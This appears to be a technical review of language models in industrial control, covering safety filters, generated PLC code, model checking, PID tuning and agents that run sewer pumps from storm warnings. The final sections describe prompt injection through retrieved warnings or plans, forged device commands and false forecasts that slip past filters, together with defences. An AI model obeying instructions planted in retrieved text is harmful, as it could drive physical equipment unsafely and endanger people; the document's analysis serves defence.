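Ames and colleagues present the theorem behind this filter. If every state has an available command that satisfies the condition, and h has a nonzero slope at the edge of the safe set, then any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the condition keeps the plant inside that set. If noise or a small modelling error pushes the plant out anyway, the same condition drives it back. Rosenthal's check had no comparable way to return the plant to the safe set.

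The theorem treats control as continuous. A PLC that recalculates the limit every 50 milliseconds comes close, but a check that runs every five minutes does not, because the level in a tank with a blocked outlet can rise 3 metres between checks. This kind of barrier filter therefore belongs near the regulatory layer, between the controller and the valve. Finding a suitable h is much harder for a column with 82 state variables than for a tank with one.

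### What the guarantee depends on

A barrier filter and a simulation check can both run exactly as designed and still let a plant reach a dangerous state. Between them, the two methods rely on six assumptions, and any one can fail:

- The model matches the plant. Suppose a worn inlet valve leaks one litre a second when closed, and the outlet has blocked. The filter orders the valve shut, but the level keeps rising by half a millimetre a second, past the limit. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a large enough difference between plant and model invalidates the guarantee.
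- The measurements are true. If the level sensor reads 20 centimetres low, the filter allows the true level to approach 3.8 metres. Engineers can lower the limit by the largest error they expect, or build the uncertainty into the barrier function, a problem that *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) addresses.
- The constraints are complete. Rosenthal's nine constraints cover purity, liquid, flows and actuators, but not pressure. On a real column, a proposal that kept both products pure while the pressure rose too high would pass.
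- Disturbances stay within those assumed. Rosenthal's simulation freezes the feed at its present value. In the experiments the feed changed after five minutes, so the check had assessed the first proposal against 30 minutes of a feed that lasted only five.
- The simulation looks far enough ahead. This concerns only the simulation check, because a barrier filter tests the present state and runs no forecast. If one litre a second more enters the tank than leaves it, the level climbs from 2.0 metres to 3.6 in about 53 minutes. A 30-minute simulation ends at 2.9 metres and finds nothing wrong.
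- The fallback is safe. In the column, the last accepted target had already drifted when the software needed it, and in the first cycle there was none.

Engineers can replace some of these assumptions with weaker ones. For instance, a simulation could test the highest and lowest feed flows the plant expects, instead of the present one, and accept only targets that pass in both cases. This would make the check stricter, and it would probably have rejected more harmless targets in the column. A separate safety instrumented system is still necessary as the last layer, because it can act on its own sensor when the check's model or measurements are wrong.

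### Checking a proposal against the piping diagram

Some errors are easier to find in a plant's drawings than in a simulation. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) checks proposals against the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's pipes, valves and sensors and how they connect. Software turns the diagram into a graph and follows the connections. It checks whether the device named in the proposal exists, whether a command can move it, and whether the proposal fits the position the device takes when it fails. It also identifies what lies downstream.

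The language model in this design only observes the plant and gives advice. Programs with fixed rules verify the actions and carry them out. Schall gave the checking program 43 proposals with deliberately inserted errors, and it caught every one in the categories it covers. In a further 50 runs with a language model, 10 to 70 percent of runs had unsafe proposals, depending on the scenario. The checking program again caught every invalid proposal in the covered categories, which include a list of forbidden actions for each scenario.

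All five scenarios were synthetic. A fixed rule that catches one reference to a nonexistent valve will catch the next, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the programmers implemented the rules correctly. The score is recall, the share of errors caught. It doesn't count false alarms, so a checker that rejected everything would also score 100 percent.

In the tank example, Schall's method would stop an agent from opening a valve that a contractor had removed, if somebody had updated the diagram. A simulation might still contain the valve and approve the command. The diagram doesn't show that a setpoint of 1.8 metres leaves too little water for noon, because that depends on flows and time. A plant could use both checks, since they rely on different information and tend to miss different errors.

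The piping diagram has to be accurate and machine-readable. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (2026) reports that older drawings are still difficult to convert because they follow different standards and existing methods for recognising symbols break easily. It proposes using language models that can process images, but their mistakes could then enter the data the checker relies on. If a model misses a bypass pipe, every later check will miss it too, so an engineer would need to compare the converted diagram with the plant before the checker uses it.

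### What researchers have proven about stability

Control engineers want to prove that a plant will stay within its limits, but also that it is stable, meaning that it settles after a disturbance instead of swinging ever more widely. In their survey *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) found almost no stability proofs for systems with a language model in the control loop.

They do offer an outline of how a proof could work. The language model chooses a parameter θ, such as a setpoint, and a fast conventional controller does the rest. The model's choice is the ideal value plus an error:

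θ = θ* + δ

The outline needs a limit on how often the error exceeds any given size ε:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

It also needs the conventional loop to be input-to-state stable, meaning that a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation. If both conditions hold, the plant should stay within a certain distance of its ideal behaviour, and that distance grows with the model's error and the time between its decisions. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because the conditions would have to be established separately for each system. They are less careful in their introduction, where they describe the framework as guaranteeing stability.

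Researchers can prove that the conventional loop is stable, but they have no general upper bound on the language model's error. A model can assign high probabilities to wrong outputs, so engineers can't infer its error rate from those probabilities. Du and Chan consider finding such a bound the most important open theoretical problem in the field.

Bounding the setpoint puts a crude limit on the model's error. If the tank's PLC accepts only setpoints between 1.0 and 3.0 metres, the error cannot exceed 2 metres, and a PID loop that is stable for every setpoint in that range will keep the level under control. But the range includes 1.8 metres, which is too low for the noon draw, and the loop would hold the level steady there. A useful guarantee would need a tighter limit, in this case at most about 70 centimetres below the intended 2.8 metres.

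The other difficulties more closely resemble problems in existing theory. Du and Chan treat a slow answer as a delay, a failed request as a lost message, and a number written in text fragments as a rounded signal. Control engineers have studied all of these in systems that communicate over networks, and could use the same methods to work out, for example, how long a plant can safely run on old targets.

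Across the survey, the guarantees are weaker the more directly a language model acts on the plant, with the weakest where it issues the control actions itself. They are strongest where the model writes a program or a set of rules in advance and engineers verify these by conventional methods before they reach the equipment.

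## Language models that write the control program or tune the controller

Du and Chan found the strongest guarantees where a language model finishes its work before the plant runs. The model writes a control program or chooses the constants of a PID loop, engineers check the result, and a conventional controller then runs it. As with a copilot's suggestions, the model makes no random draws while the plant is running, and an update from its provider can't change the program.

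Any mistake also stays in the program. A live agent that picks a wrong setpoint may pick a better one five minutes later, but a PLC with a 50-millisecond cycle runs a wrong line about 1.7 million times a day. At that rate, a coincidence of signals with a one-in-a-million chance in each cycle will occur nearly twice a day on average.

### Generating, compiling, verifying and repairing

In October 2024 Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Agents4PLC*, described a system that later benchmarks still use for comparison. It divides a PLC programmer's job among several language-model agents and some ordinary software:

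1. Plan. One agent looks up manuals and sample code, and another draws up several plans and ranks them.
2. Generate. A coding agent follows the first plan and writes the program in Structured Text, a PLC language that resembles Pascal.
3. Compile. A compiler looks for syntax errors.
4. Verify. A model checker, a program that searches all the states another program can reach, tests the code against a list of written properties.
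5. Repair. If the third or fourth step fails, a debugging agent receives the error and suggests a fix. After a set number of rounds, the system moves on to the next plan.

Liu and colleagues tested it on 16 easy and 7 medium tasks, for which people had written and checked the properties.

| Model | Easy: compiled | Easy: passed | Medium: compiled | Medium: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
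| DeepSeek V2.5 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The paper defines a pass in two ways. The first definition requires the code to compile and meet the functional requirements, while the second requires only that 80 percent of the code compile. The figures fit only the first, because all of GPT-4o's programs compiled but more than half of them failed.

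The sample code, retrieved documents and syntax hints given to the coding agent helped less than the design suggests. Without any of them, GPT-4o still passed 7 easy tasks, though no medium ones. Removing only the retrieved documents raised the number of easy tasks it passed from 8 to 11. GPT-4o's code always compiled at the first attempt, so the experiments hardly tested the repair of syntax errors.

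### Running the programs instead of only compiling them

Newer models write much better PLC code. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 tasks and ran each generated program alongside a reference program with identical inputs. They compared all the outputs after every PLC cycle, or scan. GPT-5.5 matched the reference on 84 percent of the tasks without any help. Across all models and four ways of generating the code, 84 percent of the programs compiled but only 72 percent behaved correctly.

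Such an error can go unnoticed if a test checks only the final outputs. In one case, GPT-4o had to write a shift register, which moves each of four stored bits one place along at every step. Its program overwrote the first bit before copying it, so the new value ran through all four places at once. A reset two scans later cleared the register, and the test ended with the right outputs. Of 157 failures, checking only the final outputs would have missed 98, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34.

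The success rate also fell as programs got longer. When the reference program had at most 20 lines, 87 percent of directly generated programs were correct, compared with 49 percent when it had more than 80. Chen and colleagues raised the average success rate from 75 to 83 percent by generating five candidates, repairing those that didn't compile and choosing among them with tests that the same model had written in advance. GPT-5.5 gained only about two percentage points from this method.

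A generated program can meet its written requirements and still fail when it controls machinery. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected generated programs to a simulated plant. In one example, a program signals a gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes more slowly than expected, even within its permitted range, the lift rises without the workpiece.

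GPT-5.5 succeeded in 84 percent of runs on easy and medium tasks and 24.5 percent on hard tasks, where independent jobs share equipment. In the hard tasks that involved positioning machinery, 65 percent of runs broke at least one safety constraint.

Extra checks gave mixed results. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026) cites earlier work in which a syntax checker, a compiler and a model checker raised the success rate of generated PLC code from 47 to 72 percent. Kim and colleagues adapted four systems of this kind, all using GPT-5.5, and found no consistent gain in the simulated plant. On the hard positioning tasks, GPT-5.5 alone succeeded in 23 percent of runs, while their version of Agents4PLC succeeded in none. Their adaptations had limited budgets, so the original systems might have done better. But a compiler does not check for physical problems such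 as a slow gripper, and a model checker can account for them only if someone has described them.

### A proof about two valves

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines model checking as deciding whether a formal model of a system satisfies a specification. Suppose the tank gets a second inlet, and the liquids from valves A and B react violently if they flow in together. The specification has one property, which must hold in every state the program can reach:

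NOT (openA AND openB)

A first version of the program checks what the other valve's command was in the previous cycle:

openA := requestA AND NOT previousB

openB := requestB AND NOT previousA

An engineer who tests the two request buttons one after the other finds nothing wrong. The model checker starts with both valves closed, tries all four combinations of requests, and finds that both valves open if both requests arrive in the same cycle. It returns this sequence as a counterexample, which an engineer or a debugging agent can use for the repair. In the second version, each line uses the latest value of the other command:

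openA := requestA AND NOT openB

openB := requestB AND NOT openA

The PLC runs the lines in order, so the second line now uses the result the first has just produced. The table shows which valve each combination leaves open.

| Open before the cycle | No request | A requested | B requested | Both requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | A | B | A |
| A | Neither | A | B | A |
| B | Neither | Neither | B | B |

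None of the twelve results has both valves open, and every result leads back to one of the three rows. This proves, as no amount of ordinary testing could, that both valves will never be open at once, whatever the sequence of requests and however long it runs.

Real programs have far more states. A single 16-bit sensor reading has 65,536 possible values, and two such readings have more than four billion combinations. Liu and colleagues identify this state explosion as a common obstacle. One way around it is bounded model checking, which searches only a limited number of cycles. A search of 100 cycles covers five seconds of the tank's operation, so it can't find a fault that takes 20 seconds to develop.

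### Both valves open in spite of the proof

The proven property covers the commands sent to the valves, but the valves' actual positions may not match them. If valve A is open and only B's request is on, the program commands A to close and B to open in the same cycle. If A takes 20 seconds to close, both liquids flow into the tank during that time, even though the proof is correct.

A restart can cause the same accident. Suppose A is a valve that stays in position without power, and the power fails while it is open. The PLC restarts with both commands set to "closed", the state the model checker started from. If B's request is on, the program opens B in the first cycle.

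Engineers can deal with both cases by fitting each valve with a switch that signals when it has closed, and by changing the program to wait for the signal:

openB := requestB AND NOT openA AND closedA

The line for valve A needs the matching condition. But if A's switch sticks in the "closed" position, the program again opens B too early, and the original property still holds.

A stronger property would forbid both valves from being physically open, even with one switch stuck. To check it, engineers must add valve movement and the switch fault to the formal model. The model checker would then find a counterexample for every program that relies on the single switch, because no program can detect a stuck switch without another measurement. The plant would need a second switch or a flow meter.

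A specification can also be so weak that a program can satisfy it while ignoring its inputs. A program that never opens either valve satisfies the original property, so the engineers should add a requirement that a valve opens within two cycles if only its own request stays on. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a light should be on only when one button is pressed and another is not, but the property they print just requires the light to be on in that case. A program that left it on permanently would pass, unless a second property required it to be off the rest of the time.

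### When the same model writes the code and the specification

Few plants have someone who can write formal properties. If the user doesn't supply any, a language model in Agents4PLC writes them based on the user's request, industry standards and general safety requirements.

Kim and colleagues found that a program from their version of Agents4PLC satisfied its generated properties but then waited forever to release a workpiece onto a receiver. Both the code and the properties required the receiver to confirm receipt before the release, but in the plant the receiver could confirm only afterwards.

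That mistake only stopped the machine. If a model treated the signal from valve A's switch as meaning "open" when it meant "closed", and repeated the error in the property, the program would pass the check and open B while A was open.

Some researchers partly separate the two tasks. Chen and colleagues had the model write its tests before the code, in a separate context, so that neither could influence the other. They point out that the same misunderstanding can still appear in both, since the model and the task description are the same. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), language-model agents infer the specifications and conventional solvers check the code against them. A solver can prove that code meets an inferred specification but can't determine whether the plant's owner would have wanted that specification.

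*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a method even less suitable for a plant, in which the language model uses one description to write the code, the formal model of the code and the mapping between them. A mistake in the formal model could then make faulty code look correct. In another reviewed study, the researchers corrected the formal models by hand before checking them.

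An engineer who writes the specification from the plant's hazards, without seeing the generated code, is less likely to repeat the code's errors. Even careful specifications benefit from a second reader. Kim and colleagues revised 18 of their 100 task descriptions in response to a review by four practitioners.

Engineers can also test a specification by planting faults in the program. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) contains 50 verification tasks with expected verdicts, and 30 of them pair a safe program with one or more faulty versions. For the two valves, an engineer could delete "AND NOT openA" and run the model checker again. If every property still passes, the specification has a gap. This method covers only the faults that somebody has thought of.

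A system that combines several checks can still accept bad programs and reject good ones. *SemaPLC* (2026) uses specification, compilation and runtime checks to decide whether a program is ready for delivery. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the system with GPT-4o and ran it on their 301 tasks. It accepted 75 programs, six of which failed the independent test, and rejected 42 that passed.

### Tuning a controller with a language model

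A language model can also choose only the constants of the PID loops and leave the control program unchanged. Its output is then a few numbers instead of pages of code, and engineers can compare those numbers with the results of decades-old tuning methods. *Numbers Beat Words* (Shu, Chen and Li, 2026) makes this comparison in simulation, mostly with Qwen3-14B, a model small enough to run on a plant's own workstation.

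The first test used a chemical reactor with a single control loop. The classical method makes the loop oscillate by switching its input between two values, then uses a formula to calculate controller settings from the size and period of the oscillation. These settings gave an integrated absolute error of 0.106, close to the best value of 0.102 found by a numerical search. The language model received feedback on its earlier proposals and reached an error of 0.162.

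The second plant had four tanks and two pumps, and each pump affected both controlled levels. The test required one level to rise while the other fell. Shu and colleagues added a penalty for pump movement to the tracking error, so these totals are not comparable with the reactor's.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| No control | 22.7 |
| Classical method, one loop at a time | 28.6 |
| Language model without process information | 29.7 |
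| Language model told how the pumps affect the levels | 16.9 |
| The same, then a numerical optimiser | 12.0 |
| Virtual reference feedback tuning, then the same optimiser | 11.1 |

Virtual reference feedback tuning is an established method that calculates the controller settings from one experiment, which records the plant's response to a series of input steps. The engineer has to choose how fast the controlled plant should respond. When the language model was also used for this choice, it gave a usable answer in 8 of 10 runs. The median of the response times already measured worked in all 10.

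The language model did reduce the number of trials needed. It found usable settings for the tanks in 18 simulated trials, while one general-purpose search needed about 360 to do so reliably. On a plant with three inputs, the model and optimiser together needed about 294 trials, compared with 2,400 for the same search. Shu and colleagues didn't test the established method on that plant.

Part of the model's consistency was an unintended effect of a sample answer that the researchers had put in the prompt to show the required format. The sample had a gain of 200 for one loop and 8 for the other, and the model's proposals kept a similar proportion. The researchers first took this as a sign that the model was reasoning about the plant. When they made the sample's gains equal, the results varied more but the average cost fell to 13.9. Two of five runs also reached the better type of solution that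 the established method finds, which the original sample had been steering the model away from.

In *An LLM-Driven Workflow for Automated Process Control Strategy Generation and Tuning*, Luna Rueda, Hellgardt and colleagues (2026) use an optimiser to choose the controller's settings. One of the group, Mercangöz, had let language models set heater power directly in earlier experiments. GPT-5.4 wrote the controller for a simulated gas heater, the test scenario and the code that scores each setting. The optimiser then cut the score, a measure of error, by 26.5 percent compared with the workflow's own initial settings, so the figure is not a comparison with a human design. Automatic checks confirmed that each file ran and had the required interface, but the researchers say this does not guarantee that its content is correct. If the test scenario were badly chosen, the optimiser would tune the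 controller for the wrong conditions.

### Rejecting unstable settings

In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes*, Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) simulated every proposed setting before accepting it. The response had to settle within 5 percent of the target, overshoot it by less than 15 percent and end with an error below 1 percent. If a proposal failed, the language model received the faults found in the simulation and tried again, up to eight times.

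The limits applied even when settings did well on other measures. When asked for aggressive tuning of one slow process, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed settings that had a lower total error than its conservative or balanced ones but overshot by 16.5 percent, so the software rejected them.

For a second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with a score that good performance could not rescue if the loop was unstable:

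| Proposed setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Unreadable or unstable | −1 |
| Stable, but outside the limits | −0.5 to 0 |
| Stable and within the limits | 0.5 to 1 |

One of the stability checks was the Routh–Hurwitz test, which uses the coefficients of the loop's equation to determine whether disturbances die out. Suppose the tank's valve follows its commands with a lag of 10 seconds and the controller uses only the proportional and integral terms. The equation is

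10·s³ + s² + b·Kp·s + b·Ki = 0

where b is how fast the level changes per percent of valve opening. For positive constants, the test requires Ki to be less than Kp/10. With Kp at 100, a proposed Ki of 12 fails, and the level would swing ever more widely. A Ki of 9 passes, but if wear increases the lag to 12 seconds, the limit drops to 8.3 and the same setting becomes unstable. The training score therefore also rewarded a larger phase margin, a measure of how much further the loop's response could lag before it became unstable.

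The two large models found acceptable settings in 75 to 89 percent of 100 simpler cases and 77 to 79 percent of 100 more complex ones. After training, the small model succeeded with its first proposal in 94 percent of the 200 cases. Before training, it succeeded in 31 cases, and in 25 of those it copied a setting from the examples in its prompt.

These results come from simulations in which the software had the exact equations of the process. In the four cases that Shou and colleagues present in detail, a conventional formula based on those equations had a smaller total error than either large model. A model that uses only the process's response could be more useful where nobody has such equations, but the simulation that checks its proposals would then be less reliable.

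### Tests that need a fixed program

An operator who has to approve a live command while the tank's outlet is blocked has at most 80 seconds. Engineers can spend weeks on a program that isn't running yet, and they can examine the same instructions that will later control the plant. With a live agent they can test how it usually behaves, but tomorrow's command doesn't exist yet. A fixed program allows several kinds of review:

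- Engineers can compare it line by line with the program now in service and ask for a reason for every change.
- A model checker can run overnight, and engineers can extend the specification each time they think of another fault.
- A simulator can run the program through a whole day with slow valves, stuck switches and power failures. In Rosenthal's column, a 30-minute simulation missed the drifting target because the language model had not yet chosen its later targets. A fixed program makes no new choices of that kind.
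- A second PLC can run the program on live sensor readings with its outputs disconnected. Engineers can compare its commands with those of the existing controller, though this doesn't show how the plant would respond to them.
- The plant can load the program during a planned outage and keep the old one ready.

CERN openlab's *Industrial Edge-Cloud and AI-based Agents*, a project with Siemens, is building a test bed that could support such tests. The test bed is for virtual PLCs, which run control programs on ordinary computers, and the project is measuring their cycle times and error rates. The project is also exploring agents that generate PLC code.

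These test results apply only to the version the engineers tested. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt *SemaPLC*, 138 of its final programs passed their independent test, but for 13 of them the system had only an outdated verdict. A plant can avoid this by recording a checksum, a short code calculated from the program file, with each test result and checking that it still matches before loading the program. Equipment changes also require new tests, since settings that were stable with a 10-second valve may not be stable with a 12-second one.

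## Agents that read weather warnings to run sewer pumps

A fixed program can use only the kinds of information its programmers planned for, but a storm warning is a few sentences that a forecaster writes on the day. Tian, Li and colleagues (*From Rule-based to Agentic*, 2026) used two language-model agents to read such warnings and start sewer pumps before the rain arrived. They tested the system only in simulation.

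The simulation models a real network in eastern China with 130 pipes and two pumping stations. It is a combined sewer, which carries rainwater and sewage in the same pipes, so a heavy storm can flood streets and push diluted sewage out through overflows. The larger station has a storage tank of 6,410 cubic metres and four pumps, and the smaller one has a 291-cubic-metre tank and three pumps. Fixed rules currently switch each pump on and off according to the water level in its tank. The first pump at the larger station starts when the level rises to 0.8 metres and stops when it falls to 0.5 metres, so it starts only after the water has arrived.

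The first agent turns each official warning into a record of the period, the area and the expected rainfall. The second agent receives this record, measurements from 13 points in the network, a description of the pipes and the operators' rules of thumb. It returns a one or a zero for each of the seven pumps and gives a reason. In live use, the first agent would check for new warnings every 10 minutes. For the experiments, Tian and colleagues collected the warnings from web archives beforehand, so they didn't test whether the agent could read warnings live.

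### Ten events from four storms

The table shows the combined volume of flooding and overflow, in thousands of cubic metres. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Event | Level rules | Agents | Predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2015 | 34.7 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| 26 June 2015 | 65.6 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| 27 June 2015 | 161.9 | 30.5 | 23.3 |
| 28 June 2015 | 124.6 | 25.6 | 19.1 |
| 19 August 2015 | 25.1 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
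| 30 June 2016 | 113.4 | 26.1 | 23.9 |
| 1 July 2016 | 146.9 | 23.4 | 22.1 |
| 2 July 2016 | 179.0 | 45.9 | 23.7 |
| 3 July 2016 | 207.7 | 64.2 | 34.2 |
| 4 July 2016 | 107.3 | 28.6 | 16.6 |

The agents cut the volume by 69.1 to 90.6 percent compared with the level rules. Model predictive control did better in every event, with cuts of 78.9 to 95.3 percent. (The paper's text gives 91.9 percent as the upper end, which doesn't match its own results for 26 June 2015.)

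Predictive control used information that no real operator has, namely the level and flow everywhere in the network and the exact rainfall for the next 30 minutes. Each decision took longer to compute than the 10 minutes between decisions. Tian and colleagues included it as a near-ideal standard, and the agents performed fairly close to it with far fewer measurements.

The ten events come from about four storms, so they are not independent. The three in late June 2015 belong to one storm and the last five to another. Every storm brought both an official warning and heavy rain, so the results don't show what the agents would do if a warning were wrong.

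### What the warnings contributed

The agents could use a written forecast of heavy rain in "central and southern Anhui" without anyone first turning it into a number, and they started pumps before the tank levels rose. The warnings are free and public, which makes them attractive to a city that can't afford sensors throughout its sewers.

The level rules had no forecast, however, so the comparison can't separate the value of the warnings from the value of the language model. Each warning has a colour that stands for a rainfall threshold, such as blue for 50 millimetres in 12 hours and orange for 50 millimetres in 3 hours. An ordinary program could read the colour and search the text for place names. Tian and colleagues did not compare the agents with a simple rule that starts the same pumps whenever a warning names the region.

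The published examples also suggest that the agents lost much of the detail in the warnings. In examples from June 2015, August 2015 and July 2016, the second agent received or cited the same forecast of 30 millimetres in six hours, although two of the warnings were blue and one was orange. That forecast is too low for an orange warning, so the figure may be a default value.

Other information seems to have come from the recorded storm. In a sample log for 2 June 2015, the agent's input included a peak of 7.2 millimetres an hour. This is the highest hourly value in the rainfall record for the event, while the official warnings that day forecast local peaks of 50 to 80. In another example, the model expected the heaviest rain at 23:00, a time that does not appear in the warning. If the agents received parts of the rainfall record, they had information that no live system could have, and the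 benefit in practice would be smaller.

The prompt also describes the original pump commands as the output of PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that the main text never mentions. The reference may be left over from an earlier project. If a trained controller did supply those commands, it is partly responsible for the results.

### Stored advice, timing checks and a return to the level rules

Tian and colleagues surround the second agent with several safeguards:

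- The software stores each recommendation and reuses it until a new warning arrives. This saves calls to the model and avoids switching the pumps too often.
- If the forecast rain is more than an hour away, the level rules stay in control.
- Within that hour, a further check considers the current rainfall and water levels before the software adopts the recommendation.
- The agent may switch on a pump that is off, but it may not switch off a running one.

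If a warning is missing or a recommendation fails the checks, the level rules continue to run the pumps. This is a sound fallback because the city keeps the control it already has.

The checks are less dependable. The published prompts show that a language model checks the timing, much as one checked the temperatures in the heater experiments. The prompts also contain conflicting rules. One forbids early pumping more than an hour before the rain, while another allows the same pumps to run moderately under normal conditions. In one example, the model MiniMax-M3 estimated that rain was about 11 hours away, cited both rules and recommended switching on a pump. The paper doesn't report whether the timing check blocked this recommendation.

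The sample log for 2 June 2015 records 1,069 timing checks, each with the result that it was too early to act. If the log covers the whole event, the level rules controlled the pumps throughout, and it is hard to see how the agents cut the event's volume by 74.6 percent.

### The same prompt in other words

Tian and colleagues also ran the system with three other language models and found no statistically significant differences in control. They then replaced terms in the prompts with near-synonyms, such as "alert" for "early warning", and measured how much the results varied:

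coefficient of variation = σ/μ × 100%

Here σ is the standard deviation of control performance across the different wordings, and μ is the average. Moonshot-v1-8k varied least, with a σ/μ of 4.8 percent. If it cut flooding and overflow by 80 percent on average, the standard deviation would be about 4 percentage points. Random sampling may account for some of this variation.

At least one substitution changed the meaning by replacing the official term for 100 to 250 millimetres of rain in a day with the term for more than 250. A controller that relies on the forecast might reasonably respond to this change, so low variation could also mean that the amount of rain had little effect on the model's output.

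### Response times below 50 milliseconds

Tian and colleagues report that all four models responded in less than 50 milliseconds, and two of them in less than 20. These times are surprisingly short for models that run on a provider's servers. In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that sending one message to a local server took 36 milliseconds on average in a home network where agents control lights and switches, even with no language model involved.

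One explanation that Moonshot-v1-8k gave for its pump commands is about 110 words long in English. The model would have to produce more than 5,000 words a second to generate it in 20 milliseconds. The models in the mixing-tank and heater experiments took seconds to answer.

Tian and colleagues call their figures API call times, meaning the time for a request to a hosted model. They report tokens per call but don't say what they timed or whether the average includes steps that reused a stored recommendation. Including those steps could explain the figures. The sample log contains two calls for new recommendations and 1,069 timing checks. If each call took 10 seconds and the software averaged the total over 1,069 steps, the result would be about 19 milliseconds per step.

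Ten seconds would still be fast enough for sewer pumps that need a decision every 10 minutes. But the paper also claims that predictive control takes at least 25,000 times as long as the agents, and with 10-second calls the ratio would be closer to 100. The difference would matter more in a faster process, such as the tank with the blocked outlet.

### A false warning that breaks no rule

An accurate regional warning can still be misleading for one city. The forecasts of 2 June 2015 covered parts of several provinces, which helps to explain why they predicted local peaks about ten times higher than the peak in the rainfall record for Chaohu, where the sewers are.

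Warnings can also be out of date. The software keeps a recommendation until new data arrive, so it may treat a failed connection to the weather service as if nothing had changed. In the published instructions for live use, the script that collects warnings adds new and changed ones to its daily files but records expired ones only in a separate file. A controller that read only the daily files would not detect that a warning had ended.

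A false warning could cause an overflow without breaking any limit, as this example with invented figures shows. An upstream tank holds 3,000 cubic metres, below the level at which the rules start its pump. A basin downstream has 3,000 cubic metres of free space, and the example ignores its normal outflow. A false warning forecasts heavy rain over the upper district at 18:00.

1. At 17:00 the forecast rain is an hour away, so the timing check allows early pumping. The agent switches on a pump that moves 1,800 cubic metres an hour.
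2. At 18:00 no rain has fallen, but the warning is still in force and the pump keeps running.
3. By 18:30 the pump has moved 2,700 cubic metres. The tank is above its minimum level, the basin is below its maximum and the pump is within its rated capacity.
4. A cloudburst that nobody forecast then sends 1,500 cubic metres from the lower district into the basin. The basin has room for only 300, and the other 1,200 overflow.

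If the agent had done nothing, the basin would have taken all the water with 1,500 cubic metres to spare. The free space is now in the upstream tank, and no pump can send the water back.

The ban on switching off a running pump doesn't help here, because it guards against pumping too little. Separate limits on the tank and the basin don't help either. *PLCBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can turn access to controllers into physical effects, found that preventing extreme individual levels does not rule out harmful combinations of levels.

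Discovering at 18:30 that the warning was false would also be too late. *RISK* (2026), a study of manufacturing, chemical and water-treatment testbeds, describes ten attack scenarios in which a process could not recover safely even though the manipulation stopped as soon as it was detected.

Waiting for a rain gauge to confirm the warning would prevent the mistake but lose most of the head start. The paper is inconsistent about whether such confirmation is required. According to the main text, the software adopts a recommendation only if rain is increasing or water levels are already high, but in the published prompt for the timing check, an official warning within the hour is enough.

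### Text that contains instructions

A false forecast misinforms the agent about the weather. Malicious text can also give the agent instructions, as in the prompt injection through the tank's production plan. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an authority mismatch, because the text influences the agent even though its source has no right to direct it. The attacker does not need access to the agent or its user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites tests in which such attacks succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

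These attacks work because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the retrieved text as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in it forces the model to treat the retrieved text only as information. *Risky-Bench* (2026) found that agents place special trust in their tools' results.

*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) warns that attackers with no direct access to a system may be able to make its equipment move unsafely through the data its agent retrieves. Such attacks can't affect the level rules, which use only the water level.

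*Physical AI* (2026) proposes letting outside content help an agent understand its surroundings, but not authorise new goals, override restrictions or disable protective mechanisms. A storm warning could then change the expected rainfall but not the one-hour rule. One way to enforce this is to pass the second agent only fixed fields, such as a time and an amount of rain. Tian and colleagues also include an excerpt of text about the event in the second agent's prompt, so free text can reach the model that chooses the pumps.

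A filter for prompt injection removes instructions but does not check whether the remaining information is true. A false rain forecast such as "120 millimetres from 18:00" would pass the filter because it contains no instruction and looks exactly like a real forecast.

An attacker may also be able to bypass the language model. Zhan and colleagues studied the connections between agents and devices rather than prompt injection. The message server in their home network accepted commands with a forged sender or no sender. They estimate that a forged command could cause a physical action in about 117 milliseconds, too fast for a person to intervene. Digital signatures can prevent this kind of forgery, but they only confirm who issued a weather warning, not whether it is accurate.

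### Four permitted choices out of 128

Seven pumps, each on or off, allow 128 combinations. The prompts limit the agent's early pumping to three of the pumps and define four levels of intervention, from no pumps to all three. If all the pumps are initially off, this leaves four combinations. If ordinary code allowed only those four, no text in a warning could make the agent start the large stormwater pumps.

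*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, recommends this kind of separation, in which the language model only makes suggestions. For *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), researchers wrote each of the agent's tools by hand to restrict what it could do after a hallucination or a prompt injection. They also kept critical devices out of the test home.

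Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, describe the effect of a fixed list mathematically. In their system, language models propose defences for a network of connected devices, and a conventional program makes the final choice from a catalogue of ten. In simplified form:

C = f(S + δ)

Y = g(C)

S is the true situation, δ is the distortion an attacker adds, C is the set of proposals from the language models, and Y is the set of actions the system carries out. The program g accepts only actions from the catalogue and rejects combinations of actions that conflict with each other or need more resources than are available. In runs of 500 and 1,000 decisions, it never activated conflicting defences.

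No value of δ can add an eleventh action to the catalogue. But δ still affects C, so an attacker can influence which of the permitted actions the models propose. For the sewer, g would rule out 124 of the 128 combinations. The remaining four include not pumping early and pumping early with all three pumps, and the right choice between them depends on whether it will rain.

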